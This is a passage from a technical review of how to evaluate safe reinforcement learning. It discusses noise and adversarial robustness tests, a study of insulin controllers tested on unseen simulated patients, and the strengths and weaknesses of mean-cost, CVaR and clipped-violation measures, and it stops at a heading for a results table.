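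Glossop's score averaged reward over the length of each run, and under some strong disturbances an agent scored higher than its rivals because it failed sooner. Total cost has a similar weakness, because a robot that falls over at step 50 can incur cost for only 50 steps. Evaluators should record the length of every episode and decide beforehand how to count a fall.

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis that uses the same suite, treats constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer as separate measures of safety. To test whether an agent stays within its cost budget, an evaluator has to combine them by measuring constraint satisfaction while the disturbance is active.

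### Constrained agents under random noise

Gu and colleagues tested CRPO and a variant called PCRPO on a two-legged walker in Robust-Gymnasium. They added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 either to the robot's actions or to the cost signal from which the algorithm learned. CRPO's performance fell quickly. PCRPO was more robust and did better with the noise than without it. In a further test, they added noise of 0.3 to the observations, and both algorithms' reward fell.

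Noise in the cost signal can make CRPO choose the wrong update even if the errors average to zero. Over a 1,000-step episode, errors of 0.3 per step produce a typical error in the total cost of 0.3 × √1,000, or about 9.5. Near the limit, CRPO will therefore sometimes update to increase reward when it should reduce cost, or the reverse, unless it averages over many episodes. The noise was also present in training, so the results do not show how a policy trained without it would perform.

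Wan and colleagues measured violations directly when testing Fuz-RL, their addition to existing constrained algorithms. During training, Fuz-RL estimates future reward and cost from states with ten different levels of added noise, then combines the estimates using learned weights. They tested it on safe-control-gym's cart-pole and on a drone. The table shows the proportion of constraint violations for PPO-Lag alone and with Fuz-RL, averaged over ten random seeds with ten episodes each.

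| Task | Observation noise: alone / with Fuz-RL | Action disturbance: alone / with Fuz-RL | Changed parameters: alone / with Fuz-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 40% / 34% | 27% / 24% | 27% / 22% |
| Cart and pole, following a path | 35% / 38% | 18% / 18% | 21% / 22% |
| Drone, holding a position | 13% / 7% | 52% / 43% | 28% / 13% |
| Drone, following a path | 48% / 28% | 81% / 64% | 58% / 38% |

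Across all three algorithms combined with Fuz-RL, violations were lower in 29 of 36 comparisons, equal in five and higher in two. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. For the balancing task under action disturbance, the improvement is 3 percentage points, with standard deviations of 12 and 14 points, so it may be due to chance. The drone's improvement of 20 points under observation noise, with standard deviations of 4 and 5 points, is much more convincing.

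Compared with Queeney and Benosman's risk-averse method, Fuz-RL had fewer violations in only about half of the comparisons, though it usually earned more reward.

These results are evidence that Fuz-RL improves on its base algorithms, but only weak evidence that it keeps an agent safe. If the proportions are of time steps, every figure in the table is far above the 2.5% allowed by a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps. The main results also omit undisturbed episodes, so they don't show how much of PPO-Lag's 48% on the drone's path is due to sensor noise. The policy might have violated its constraints nearly as often without any noise.

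Wan and colleagues also tested Fuz-RL on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a noise factor of 0.5 in training and between 0 and 0.5 in testing. The test noise never exceeded the training noise, so the results do not show how the agents would perform with a noisier sensor than they were trained on.

### Random noise and the worst case

An agent can pass a test with random disturbances and fail one with adversarial disturbances of the same maximum size. Suppose the robot that steers for a clearance of 8 cm has a sensor error of at most 10 cm in either direction. If the error is random and changes at every step, the robot's momentum smooths out much of its effect. For example, if the path depends on the average of the last 25 errors, that average has a standard deviation of about 1.2 cm, so the robot almost never touches a zone. An adversary would make the sensor overstate the distance by 10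 cm at every step, which would put the robot 2 cm inside every zone it passes.

The random test estimates the expected cost if the real errors resemble the simulated ones. The adversarial test searches for any pattern of errors within the limit that would put the policy over budget. A failure in the adversarial test may depend on a pattern that would almost never occur by chance, but it doesn't require a malicious attacker, since a badly calibrated sensor would produce the worst pattern in this example.

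To compare random noise and an adversary fairly, an evaluator should give both the same hard limit. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm produces errors larger than 10 cm about a third of the time, while an adversary limited to 10 cm never does.

Gu and colleagues compared observation noise chosen by a language model with uniform random noise, using a four-legged robot trained with plain PPO. The language model received the robot's current state and latest rewards, and chose noise between 0.2 and 0.8. This reduced the robot's reward more than random noise from the same range did, and more frequent attacks reduced it further. But noise in this range is always positive, and uniform noise averages 0.5, so even the random version included a steady offset. The language model was also trying to lower reward. In a budget test, the adversary should try to raise cost, because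 an attack that merely stops the robot could make it look safer.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* tests agents against an adversary that tries to cause violations or make the robot fail at its task. The paper's method, JointSAC, trains an agent and an adversary together, and the adversary observes the agent's action before choosing a disturbance. The test covered eleven tasks with a cost limit of zero, with five training runs per method and 300 episodes per run. JointSAC's highest mean cost on any task was 0.03. PPO-Lag exceeded the limit on all eleven tasks, usually with a mean cost between 0.25 and 1.6. A separate safety filter, which overrides actions it classifies as unsafe, also had low costs but earned less reward than JointSAC on ten of the tasks.

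PPO-Lag's worst result was a mean cost of 153 on a running task, with a standard deviation of 341 across the five runs. These numbers fit one run with a cost of about 763 and four with almost none, so the high mean reflects a rare but severe training failure more than a typical weakness to the adversary. As with Fuz-RL, the main results include no undisturbed episodes for comparison.

JointSAC's near-zero costs against the tested adversaries are stronger evidence of robustness than the same costs under random noise would be, but a different adversary might find a weakness that these missed. Because an adversary learns to exploit the particular policy it trains against, a fair comparison between methods needs a new adversary for each frozen policy, with the same limits and amount of training.

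## A full example: controllers trained on one patient and tested on others

People with diabetes respond differently to insulin, so a controller that doses one patient safely may give another too much. In the diabetes study mentioned earlier (ICML 2026), Kwon and colleagues trained controllers on one simulated patient, then tested them on others without further training. The paper covers every stage of an evaluation, from the split between training and test patients to a possible remedy, and its appendices give enough detail to check the main conclusion.

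### The simulated patients

Food raises blood glucose and insulin lowers it. Low glucose is the more urgent danger because it can make a person unconscious, while high glucose does most of its damage over years. The simulator calculates a patient's glucose minute by minute from differential equations for digestion, insulin and glucose.

Every five minutes, the controller receives 14 numbers, including the latest glucose sensor reading, the glucose trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin, something to eat, both or neither. Patients with a pump also get a steady background supply of insulin, which the controller cannot change.

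The simulator has its own safety rules. It blocks insulin when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood), blocks meals when it reads above 200, and requires an hour between doses. These rules apply in both training and testing, so the results reflect the controller and the rules together, and the same controller might do worse without the rules.

Patients differ in how fast they absorb food, how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they clear it, but the controller's input includes none of this. A policy with memory could estimate a patient's sensitivity to insulin from the effect of earlier doses, but these policies are small networks whose only input is the current 14 numbers. The simulator compensates slightly by multiplying the policy's output by a maximum dose set for each patient.

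Kwon and colleagues scored the controllers mainly on two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For most people with diabetes, the international consensus target is more than 70% of the time in this range and less than 4% below it, according to *Time in range*. The risk index also takes into account how far glucose strays. At a glucose level G, the risk is

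risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

and the index is its average over the episode. The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL, 7.7 at both ends of the range, and about 22 at both 50 and 250. A reading 20 below the range therefore counts about as much as one 70 above it.

### One training patient per group

The simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Kwon and colleagues modelled each patient with Type 1 diabetes and a pump, with Type 2 and a pump, and with Type 2 and no pump, which makes nine groups of ten patients. In Type 1 the body makes no insulin, while in Type 2 it makes some but responds weakly to it.

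They compared eight algorithms. Five have come up already: CPO, CRPO, FOCOPS, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag. RCPO also subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. PCPO and CUP first update the policy to earn more reward, then move it back towards the constraint. In each group, each algorithm trained on only the first patient for five million steps, or about 48 simulated years. The frozen policies then treated the other nine patients for seven simulated days. The table averages the results over all groups and three random seeds.

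| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | +1.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 | +2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 | +2.8 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 | +2.0 |
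| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | +2.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | +1.7 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 | +1.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | −0.4 |

Seven of the eight algorithms did worse on unseen patients, by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points of time in range. The average fall of 10.4 points is about two and a half hours per day. *Effectiveness of Telemedicine-Delivered Carbohydrate-Counting Interventions in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the international consensus associates a 5% increase in time in range with a lower risk of chronic complications. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, showed no fall, but only because it had already failed on the training patient.

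Whether the seven policies are "unsafe" on the unseen patients depends on the threshold. For safety, Kwon and colleagues require a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. All seven policies meet both requirements on the training patients and neither on the unseen patients, where they still meet the consensus target of 70% time in range.

The controllers' rates of low glucose are more worrying. On unseen patients, they ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the algorithm and the type of diabetes, while the target is less than 4% of the time. This comparison is rough because the percentages for low, normal and high glucose don't add up to 100, so they may not be shares of time. The paper also doesn't give these rates for the training patients, so we can't tell how much of the problem was already present with them.

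### Does the gap show a broken cost budget?

The policies were trained with a cost limit of 100 per one-day episode, but Kwon and colleagues report only clinical measures for the unseen patients. The table therefore shows a gap in glucose control, but not whether any policy exceeded its budget.

The two can come apart. For a steady glucose level G between 180 and 250, the cost formula reduces to

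cost per step = 0.35 × (G − 180)/50

A day has 288 steps, so a patient whose glucose stayed at 229 all day would have a cost of about 99, just within the limit, but would spend no time in range. A patient can also incur cost without leaving the range, because the full formula adds a cost when glucose is above 160 and rising.

Kwon and colleagues checked that training runs with lower costs also had lower risk indices, which gives some support for using the risk index in place of cost. However, the runs probably include PCPO's, whose risk index was four to six times as high as the others', and one outlier that extreme can produce a strong correlation by itself. It would have been simpler to report the cost on each test patient and compare it with 700, the limit for seven days at the training rate.

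The reward also makes the results harder to interpret. The agent earns most of it by reducing the predicted risk over the next two hours, and the prediction uses the same risk formula as the cost. An agent that ignored the constraint would therefore still learn to avoid dangerous glucose levels, whereas a robot in Safety Gym can earn more by cutting through a hazard zone. The budget may have had little influence on the policies, and the comparison includes no unconstrained algorithm, such as plain PPO, to measure that influence. The results are good evidence that learned glucose control transfers poorly from one patient to others, but weaker evidence about cost constraints in particular.

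### Other explanations for the gap

The fall doesn't seem to come from testing for seven days after training on one-day episodes, although errors can build up over a week. According to an appendix, the scores on the training patients also come from seven-day episodes, so the policies evidently handled the longer episodes on the patient they were trained on.

The choice of training patient is harder to rule out. If the first patient in a group happens to be easy to treat, every algorithm will score lower on the other nine, even if it generalizes perfectly. Kwon and colleagues describe the first patients as representative, but they don't report training a policy on, say, the fifth patient and testing it on that same patient. Doing this for each patient would help show whether a low score comes from a hard patient or a failure to generalize.

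Training on a single patient also makes the test severe. The agent can't learn which features of its patient are typical, so it is almost certain to do somewhat worse on other patients. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data from real patients are scarce. A developer with a good simulator could train on dozens of virtual patients, but the study doesn't measure how quickly that would shrink the gap in performance.

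The averages could also hide large differences between patients. CPO's fall from 87.3% to 76.7% might mean that every patient lost about 10.6 points, or that two thirds of the patients lost nothing while the rest dropped to 56%. A doctor might accept the controller for everyone in the first case, but would need to know whom to exclude in the second. The appendices break the results down by type of diabetes but not by patient, so they don't show what fraction of patients could use the controller safely. The standard deviations don't help, because they measure variation between random seeds.

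Nor do seven falling scores amount to seven independent confirmations, since every algorithm trained and was tested on the same patients. The three kinds of diabetes reuse the same 30 bodies too, so the test covers 27 distinct virtual people, nine in each age group. (A later section calculates how little nine cases can guarantee.)

The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the appendix, CPO's time in range on unseen patients is 81.7% for Type 1, 82.3% for Type 2 with a pump and 75.8% for Type 2 without a pump. These average about 80%, compared with 76.7% in the main table. The same calculation for all seven algorithms gives falls of about 5 to 12 points instead of 8 to 13. Both sets of figures show every algorithm doing worse on new patients, but they don't reliably support a claim that the loss exceeds ten points.

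### A filter that forecasts glucose

In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning needs safety checks at test time. Their own check is a filter that sits between the frozen policy and the patient. At each step:

1. The filter takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. A neural network, the predictor, forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair.
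3. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too close to 180, the filter subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of that pair's probability.

The filter therefore makes risky actions less likely without banning them. Suppose the policy gives a risky action a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. A penalty of 5 reduces the risky action's probability to about 6%, and a penalty of 10 reduces it to 0.04%.

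The filter also uses some fixed rules alongside the forecasts. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours emergency carbohydrates and discourages insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it ignores the forecasts, because small forecast errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary snacks. When glucose is in range, it discourages all but the two lowest dose levels.

The next table shows how many percentage points of time in range the filter added on unseen patients, for four of the algorithms.

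| Algorithm | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |

With the filter, CPO reached 95% time in range on Type 2 patients with a pump, higher than its unfiltered average on the training patients. PCPO gained at most about 2 points in the two pump settings, because the filter can only choose among the actions a policy proposes.

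Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler filter with fixed rules and no forecasts, modelled on the cut-offs in commercial insulin pumps. For CPO on Type 1 patients, it cut the rate of low glucose from 12.4% to 1.8% but raised the rate of high glucose from 0.3% to 7.1%. The forecasting filter brought the two rates to 5.5% and 0.2% and had the better risk index, but the simple rules would have scored better on a test that counted only low glucose. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the forecasts, because the forecasting filter also has a fixed cap on doses.

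The results without a pump are weaker than the averages suggest. The filter made PPO-Lag's glucose levels more variable, probably because emergency snacks cause sudden rises, although variability stayed within the usual 36% limit given in *Expert Panel Recommendations for Use of Standardized Glucose Reporting System*. With the filter, CPO's rate of low glucose averaged 9.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.6. Three non-negative numbers can have that average and spread only if one is about 29% and the others are close to zero. Without the filter, no seed can have been above about 21%, so the filter seems to have made low glucose more common for one seed. CRPO improved by 11.8 points, but its results have a standard deviation of exactly zero on every measure, which suggests that they come from a single run, since the simulator includes random noise.

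Another experiment tested what happens when patients ignore some recommendations. When they followed only half, filtered PPO-Lag's time in range fell from 84.4% to 80.7%, still 5 points higher than without the filter. But when patients in this experiment followed every recommendation, as in the main test, the filter improved CPO's time in range by only 3.5 points, compared with an average of 7.8 in the main results. Even the 3.5-point gain may be somewhat optimistic, because Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest time in range in this experiment.

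### Dependence on the predictor

The filter's guarantee depends on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the filter accepts an action only when the forecast stays above 70 + ε, the patient's true glucose will then stay above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. With a threshold of 80, ε is 10 mg/dL. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that fail the forecast check, which are penalised but can still be picked by the policy.

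Kwon and colleagues set this margin at about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL. But in another test, the predictor's mean error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with Type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with Type 1, and it exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups. The guarantee still holds formally in those groups, but α may be so large that the guarantee means very little. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, also check insulin doses against forecasts, but they calibrate the predictor's uncertainty too. A margin based on this calibration could be wider for children than for adults.

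The predictor may also have been trained on data from the test patients, although the policies were not. Kwon and colleagues trained it on 15 days of simulated data for each age group and evaluated it on five further days, but they don't say whether the 15 days left out the test patients. If those patients were included, the filter's gains would overstate how much it could help a patient whose data was not used in training. Even if they were excluded, the predictor adjusts to each patient using samples of that patient's own data. Until it has enough history, the filter relies on its fixed rules alone, so the first hours of treatment need a separate score, like the first 100 steps of the robot shield described earlier.

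## Averages, worst cases and what to report

The averages in the diabetes study left open whether every patient lost a little glucose control or a few patients lost a lot. An average cost leaves the same question open about a budget. Suppose an evaluator runs the hazard robot, with its budget of 25, in 20 settings. It costs 15 per episode in 16 of them and 60 in the other four. The mean is

(16 × 15 + 4 × 60)/20 = 24

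so the policy passes, although it runs at 2.4 times its budget in a fifth of the settings.

Whether the policy passes also depends on how many hard settings the evaluator happened to include. If a share p of the settings is hard, the mean is 15 + 45p, which reaches 25 when p is about 22%. With five hard settings instead of four, the policy's mean would be 26.25 and it would fail.

Averaging can have the same effect within a single setting. If the robot incurs a cost of 10 in 90 episodes and 150 in the other ten, the mean is again 24, so a test that checks each setting separately still counts this one as within budget. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives a general version of this example. A policy that incurs no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest meets its budget whenever 0.05L is within that budget. With a budget of 25, L can be as high as 500, which means spending half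 of an episode in hazard zones.

### Five measures of the same costs

Let M be the number of test settings and C_j the policy's expected cost in setting j, which the evaluator estimates by averaging over episodes. The last column shows the value of each measure for the 20 settings above.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | (C₁ + … + C_M)/M | 24 |
| Safe fraction | Number of settings with C_j ≤ d, divided by M | 80% |
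| Mean excess | [max(0, C₁ − d) + … + max(0, C_M − d)]/M | 7 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | Average of the 0.2M highest costs | 60 |
| Maximum | Highest C_j | 60 |

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, depends on the share of cases it covers. Over the worst 40% of these settings it would be (4 × 60 + 4 × 15)/8 = 37.5. For a worst share α, the general definition is

CVaR = the smallest value, over all numbers η, of η + [average of max(0, C_j − η)]/α

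CVaR can also be computed when the worst share is not a whole number of settings. The worst 10% of a 64-setting grid is 6.4 settings, so the six highest costs count fully and the seventh counts with a weight of 0.4. Notation varies between papers. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write CVaR with a subscript of 0.1 for the worst 10%, while Hou and colleagues use a confidence level, so their 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. Writing "worst 10%" in words is clearest.

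All five measures also work for episodes, with each episode's cost in place of C_j. In the setting with 90 low-cost episodes and ten high-cost ones, 90% of episodes are within budget, the mean excess is 12.5 and the CVaR over the worst 10% is 150.

Two policies can rank in opposite orders depending on the measure. Suppose a second policy has a cost of 26 in all 20 settings. It does worse than the first policy on mean cost, which is over budget, and on safe fraction, which is zero, but better on mean excess (1 compared with 7) and maximum cost (26 compared with 60). If a cost of 60 means a broken robot and a cost of 26 means a few extra scratches, the second policy is safer.

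The safe fraction counts violations and ignores their size, while the mean excess combines the two:

mean excess = share of cases over budget × average amount over budget in those cases

In the example, this is 20% × 35 = 7. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use the same equation in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* to explain some conflicting results. They tested agents with fixed weights on unseen tasks, including robots running under unfamiliar speed limits. With a four-legged robot, their method, A-Lag, exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for the method it builds on. Yet both had a mean excess of about 2.2, because when they exceeded the budget, A-Lag went over by about 12 on average and the older method by about 6. With a two-legged runner, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but exceeded its budget more often.

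Kwon and colleagues drew a different budget for each deployment, which makes the mean cost even less informative. If an agent incurs a cost of 20 in every deployment, and the budget is 10 in half of them and 40 in the rest, its mean cost is below the mean budget of 25, but its cost is double the budget in half the deployments. Evaluators who vary the budget should subtract it from each deployment's cost before summarising the results.

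### Clip first, then average

Clipping replaces a negative excess with zero, and the result depends on whether the evaluator clips before or after averaging. Averaging the 20 settings first gives max(0, 24 − 25) = 0, because the unused budget in the 16 easy settings cancels the violations in the four hard ones. Clipping each setting first gives (16 × 0 + 4 × 35)/20 = 7.

Researchers studying learning algorithms met this problem when summing violations over training. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes the two kinds of sum and notes that a limit on the clipped sum implies a limit on the unclipped one, but not the reverse. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) say they do not consider it safe in practice to offset a violation in one episode with a low cost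 in another.

If a policy's cost alternates between slightly above and slightly below the budget, the unclipped sum stays near zero even though the policy is over budget in half of the rounds. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) give this example in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*. Their algorithm chooses a controller for a drone or a building in each round, and they bound the clipped sum, which ignores rounds under budget. But in the main version, each round's cost is an average over operating conditions, such as the drone's starting state, so a policy can be over budget in some conditions without adding to the clipped sum. They also give a second version for budgets that must hold in every condition.

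The evaluator should therefore clip at the level the promise covers. If the promise covers each setting, the evaluator averages the episodes within a setting, clips that average, and then averages across settings. If it covers each episode, the evaluator clips each episode before any averaging. Clipping earlier can raise the excess but never lower it. For the setting with ten high-cost episodes, the excess is 0 when clipped per setting and 12.5 when clipped per episode.

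Early clipping inflates the average excess when the measurements are noisy. Suppose a setting's true cost is exactly at the budget of 25, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The true excess is zero, but the measured excess averages about 2, because clipping sets the negative errors to zero and keeps the positive ones. A small mean excess may therefore be only noise.

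### Safety Gym's scores

Ray and colleagues compare algorithms in Safety Gym using three scores, each relative to plain PPO in the same environment:

- normalised return = J_r / (J_r of PPO)
- normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c of PPO − d)
- normalised cost rate = ρ / (ρ of PPO)

J_r and J_c are the average return and cost per episode at the end of training. The cost rate ρ is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. The table averages the scores over 18 environments, with three training runs in each, and lists the algorithms from the smallest violation to the largest. Plain PPO scores 1 in every column by definition.

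| Algorithm | Violation | Cost rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |

In an environment where plain PPO costs 100 per episode, a violation score of 0.026 corresponds to a cost of about 27, and CPO's score of 0.593 corresponds to about 69. Ray and colleagues say the average violation should be zero or within noise of it. The two Lagrangian methods roughly achieve this, but CPO does not.

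Clipping comes before averaging over environments and training runs, so a safe run in one environment cannot cancel a violation in another. Safe layouts can still cancel violations in other layouts, because the clipping applies to J_c, which is a mean over episodes, and every episode has a new layout. If the 20 settings in the example were layouts, the violation score would be zero. PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.026 is therefore good evidence that its average cost was close to the budget, but weak evidence of how many layouts it handled safely.

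Dividing by PPO's excess causes two further problems when evaluators use the formula in changed environments. First, a harder setting can raise the numerator and the denominator together. With a budget of 25, a constrained policy with a cost of 30 on the original floor, where PPO's cost is 75, has a violation score of 5/50 = 0.1. If their costs rise to 45 and 225 on a slick floor, the score is still 20/200 = 0.1, although the policy's excess has quadrupled. Second, if PPO is within budget in the new setting, the denominator is one millionth, so an excess of 1 gives a score of a million. Dividing the excess by the budget d avoids both problems.

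Queeney and Benosman also report costs relative to another method, in their case standard safe training in the same test environment. That method's relative cost is 1.00 by definition, so readers need the safe fraction reported beside it, 51%, to see how often it broke the budget.

Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate, the average cost per step over a training run, "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike a total, a rate allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. It counts all costs, including those within the budget, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. It is also easy to compare with the budget. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a rate of at most 0.025 means an average cost of at most 25 per episode. They admit that a very long run can have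 a low rate despite a dangerous beginning, and that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

These are good reasons for measuring harm during training, but the training cost rate does not describe a frozen policy in a new setting. Cost per step is still useful in a test, where it reveals robots that stay within budget only because they fall over early. A cost of 20 in 50 steps is below the budget of 25, but it is 16 times the allowed rate.

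Newer benchmarks have mostly kept the average. Tomilin and colleagues define the CRAX constraint for every starting state but score the mean of 128 episodes. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, as in Safety Gym, a policy could stay inside hazard zones for three entire episodes and still pass with a mean of 23.4, provided the other episodes had zero cost. The "Safe%" column in their summary table gives the share of the eight environments in which an algorithm's average cost was below 25. Each environment has a separately trained policy, so this is not a safe fraction over settings.

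Even methods with stricter aims than a low average cost are evaluated on average cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* trains agents to avoid individual unsafe states, but follows its benchmark's standard protocol, which averages cost over episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses CVaR to control cost during training, but its Safety-Gymnasium tables report mean cost, as Tetteh and Fleming point out.

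### How large the tails are

To measure how much the mean leaves out, Tetteh and Fleming ran final policies from Safety-Gymnasium for 100 episodes each, with a new layout every time, and averaged the ten episodes with the highest cost. The table shows some of their results for a cost budget of 25. SAC-Lag is a Lagrangian method built on the soft actor-critic algorithm, and OQ-SAC is their own method, which penalises the predicted tail of the cost distribution.

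| Algorithm and task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lag, PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| SAC-Lag, PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| OQ-SAC, PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In most of these cases the mean was also over budget, so an ordinary test would have caught the problem. The mean is misleading for CPO on PointGoal1 and OQ-SAC on PointPush1. For CPO, the worst ten episodes account for about 73% of the total cost, and the other 90 average less than 6. For OQ-SAC, the worst ten account for nearly all of it. When costs are never negative, the CVaR over the worst 10% cannot exceed ten times the mean, and OQ-SAC nearly reaches that limit.

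These policies were running on layouts from their training distribution, so their tails were present without any change to the environment. An evaluator who measures the tail only on a slick floor may attribute it to the floor. The report should therefore include the tail in the training environment as a baseline.

Since every episode had a new layout, these results also do not show whether the high-cost episodes came from hard layouts or from bad luck on ordinary ones. Running each layout several times would separate the two. The evaluator can then calculate CVaR both across layouts, using each layout's mean cost, and across episodes within a layout. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) applies the first kind to training, optimising an agent's CVaR over tasks instead of its average across them.

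### The case for averages

The main argument for reporting mean cost is that the algorithm was trained to limit it. If a policy's mean cost is 24 and its CVaR is 150, the algorithm has done what its designers intended. A policy with a large tail can even be the best solution to the training problem. The robot described earlier, which tosses a coin before each episode and drives recklessly one time in eight, has an expected cost of exactly 25 and a CVaR of 60 over the worst 10% of episodes.

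Averages also suit harm that adds up. If each step in a hazard zone wears a robot's tyres by the same amount, the owner of a thousand robots pays for the total wear, regardless of which robot or floor it comes from.

The mean also varies much less than CVaR from one test to another. For the policy that costs 150 in one episode out of ten and 10 in the rest, a test of 100 episodes will contain ten high-cost episodes on average, but seven would be unremarkable. With seven, the measured mean falls from 24 to 19.8, while the measured CVaR over the worst 10% falls from 150 to 108. Tetteh and Fleming list their reliance on ten tail episodes per policy as a limitation of their study. Training has the same problem, because CVaR estimates from sampled episodes get noisier as the tail gets narrower, as Hou and colleagues note.

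### The case for tail measures

The counterargument is that harm happens in particular places. If a warehouse's floor is among the four with a cost of 60, low costs elsewhere do not protect its workers.

Evaluators also rarely know how common each setting will be in use, and CVaR can help with this. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR equals an ordinary average under the worst permitted reweighting of the cases. For the worst 20%, the reweighting can make a setting at most five times as common as in the test. In the example, each setting has a weight of 5%, so the worst reweighting gives 25% to each of the four hard settings, and the mean becomes 60. If no setting is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the average cost in use will be at most 60. Queeney and Benosman prove a similar equivalence for their training method, which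 applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the physics.

A limit on probability is another alternative to the average. A chance constraint requires that

probability that the episode cost exceeds d ≤ δ

where δ might be 5%. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) explains that chance constraints are harder to learn than limits on expected cost, because they depend on the probability of a rare event. In a test, the corresponding measure is the share of episodes over budget.

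A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but ignores its size, so an episode that has already broken the limit can break it further without raising that probability. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that actively cause violations because this lowers the cost of the task itself. The safe fraction has the same weakness, since a developer who selects policies by it alone has no reason to prefer a cost of 30 to a cost of 300 in a setting that is already over budget.

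The probability in a claim of safety "with high probability" may also be over the randomness of learning rather than over episodes. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues is an example, and it guarantees only that the expected cost is within budget.

The maximum cost, which seems to be the natural measure of the worst case, depends heavily on the range and number of settings tested. In the earlier sweep of the robot's mass, the highest cost was 48 with a range up to 1.5 times nominal, and would have been 24 with a range up to 1.2. If 5% of possible settings are dangerous, a test of ten random settings has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, while a test of 50 has a 92% chance. A more thorough test of the same policy will therefore usually produce a higher maximum.

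Measurement noise also raises the maximum. If a policy's true cost is 20 in all 20 settings and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3, the highest measurement averages about 25.6, which is over budget. The evaluator can correct for this by rerunning the worst setting with fresh episodes and reporting the second result.

CVaR over a fixed share of settings is less sensitive than the maximum to the number of settings, because it converges as the evaluator adds more from the same range. It still depends on the range, as do the mean and the safe fraction. The maximum is most useful for identifying the setting that needs investigation, so the report should name that setting.

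Requiring CVaR to stay within the same budget of 25 is feasible for some tasks but not yet for others. On three of four tasks with running or hopping robots, OQ-SAC kept the worst 10% of episodes within budget in every training run. No method that Tetteh and Fleming tested did so on the navigation tasks, and when they tightened the constraints on PointGoal1, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. If every policy fails the limit, a buyer can't use pass or fail to choose between them, but can still compare their CVaR values. A separate CVaR limit, such as 50, may be more practical if the developer bases it on the harm the buyer can accept and sets it before the test.

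### A model results table

The table below shows invented results for one frozen policy for the hazard robot. Each row covers 20 settings, with 100 episodes in each. The mass and friction row is the example from the start of this section.

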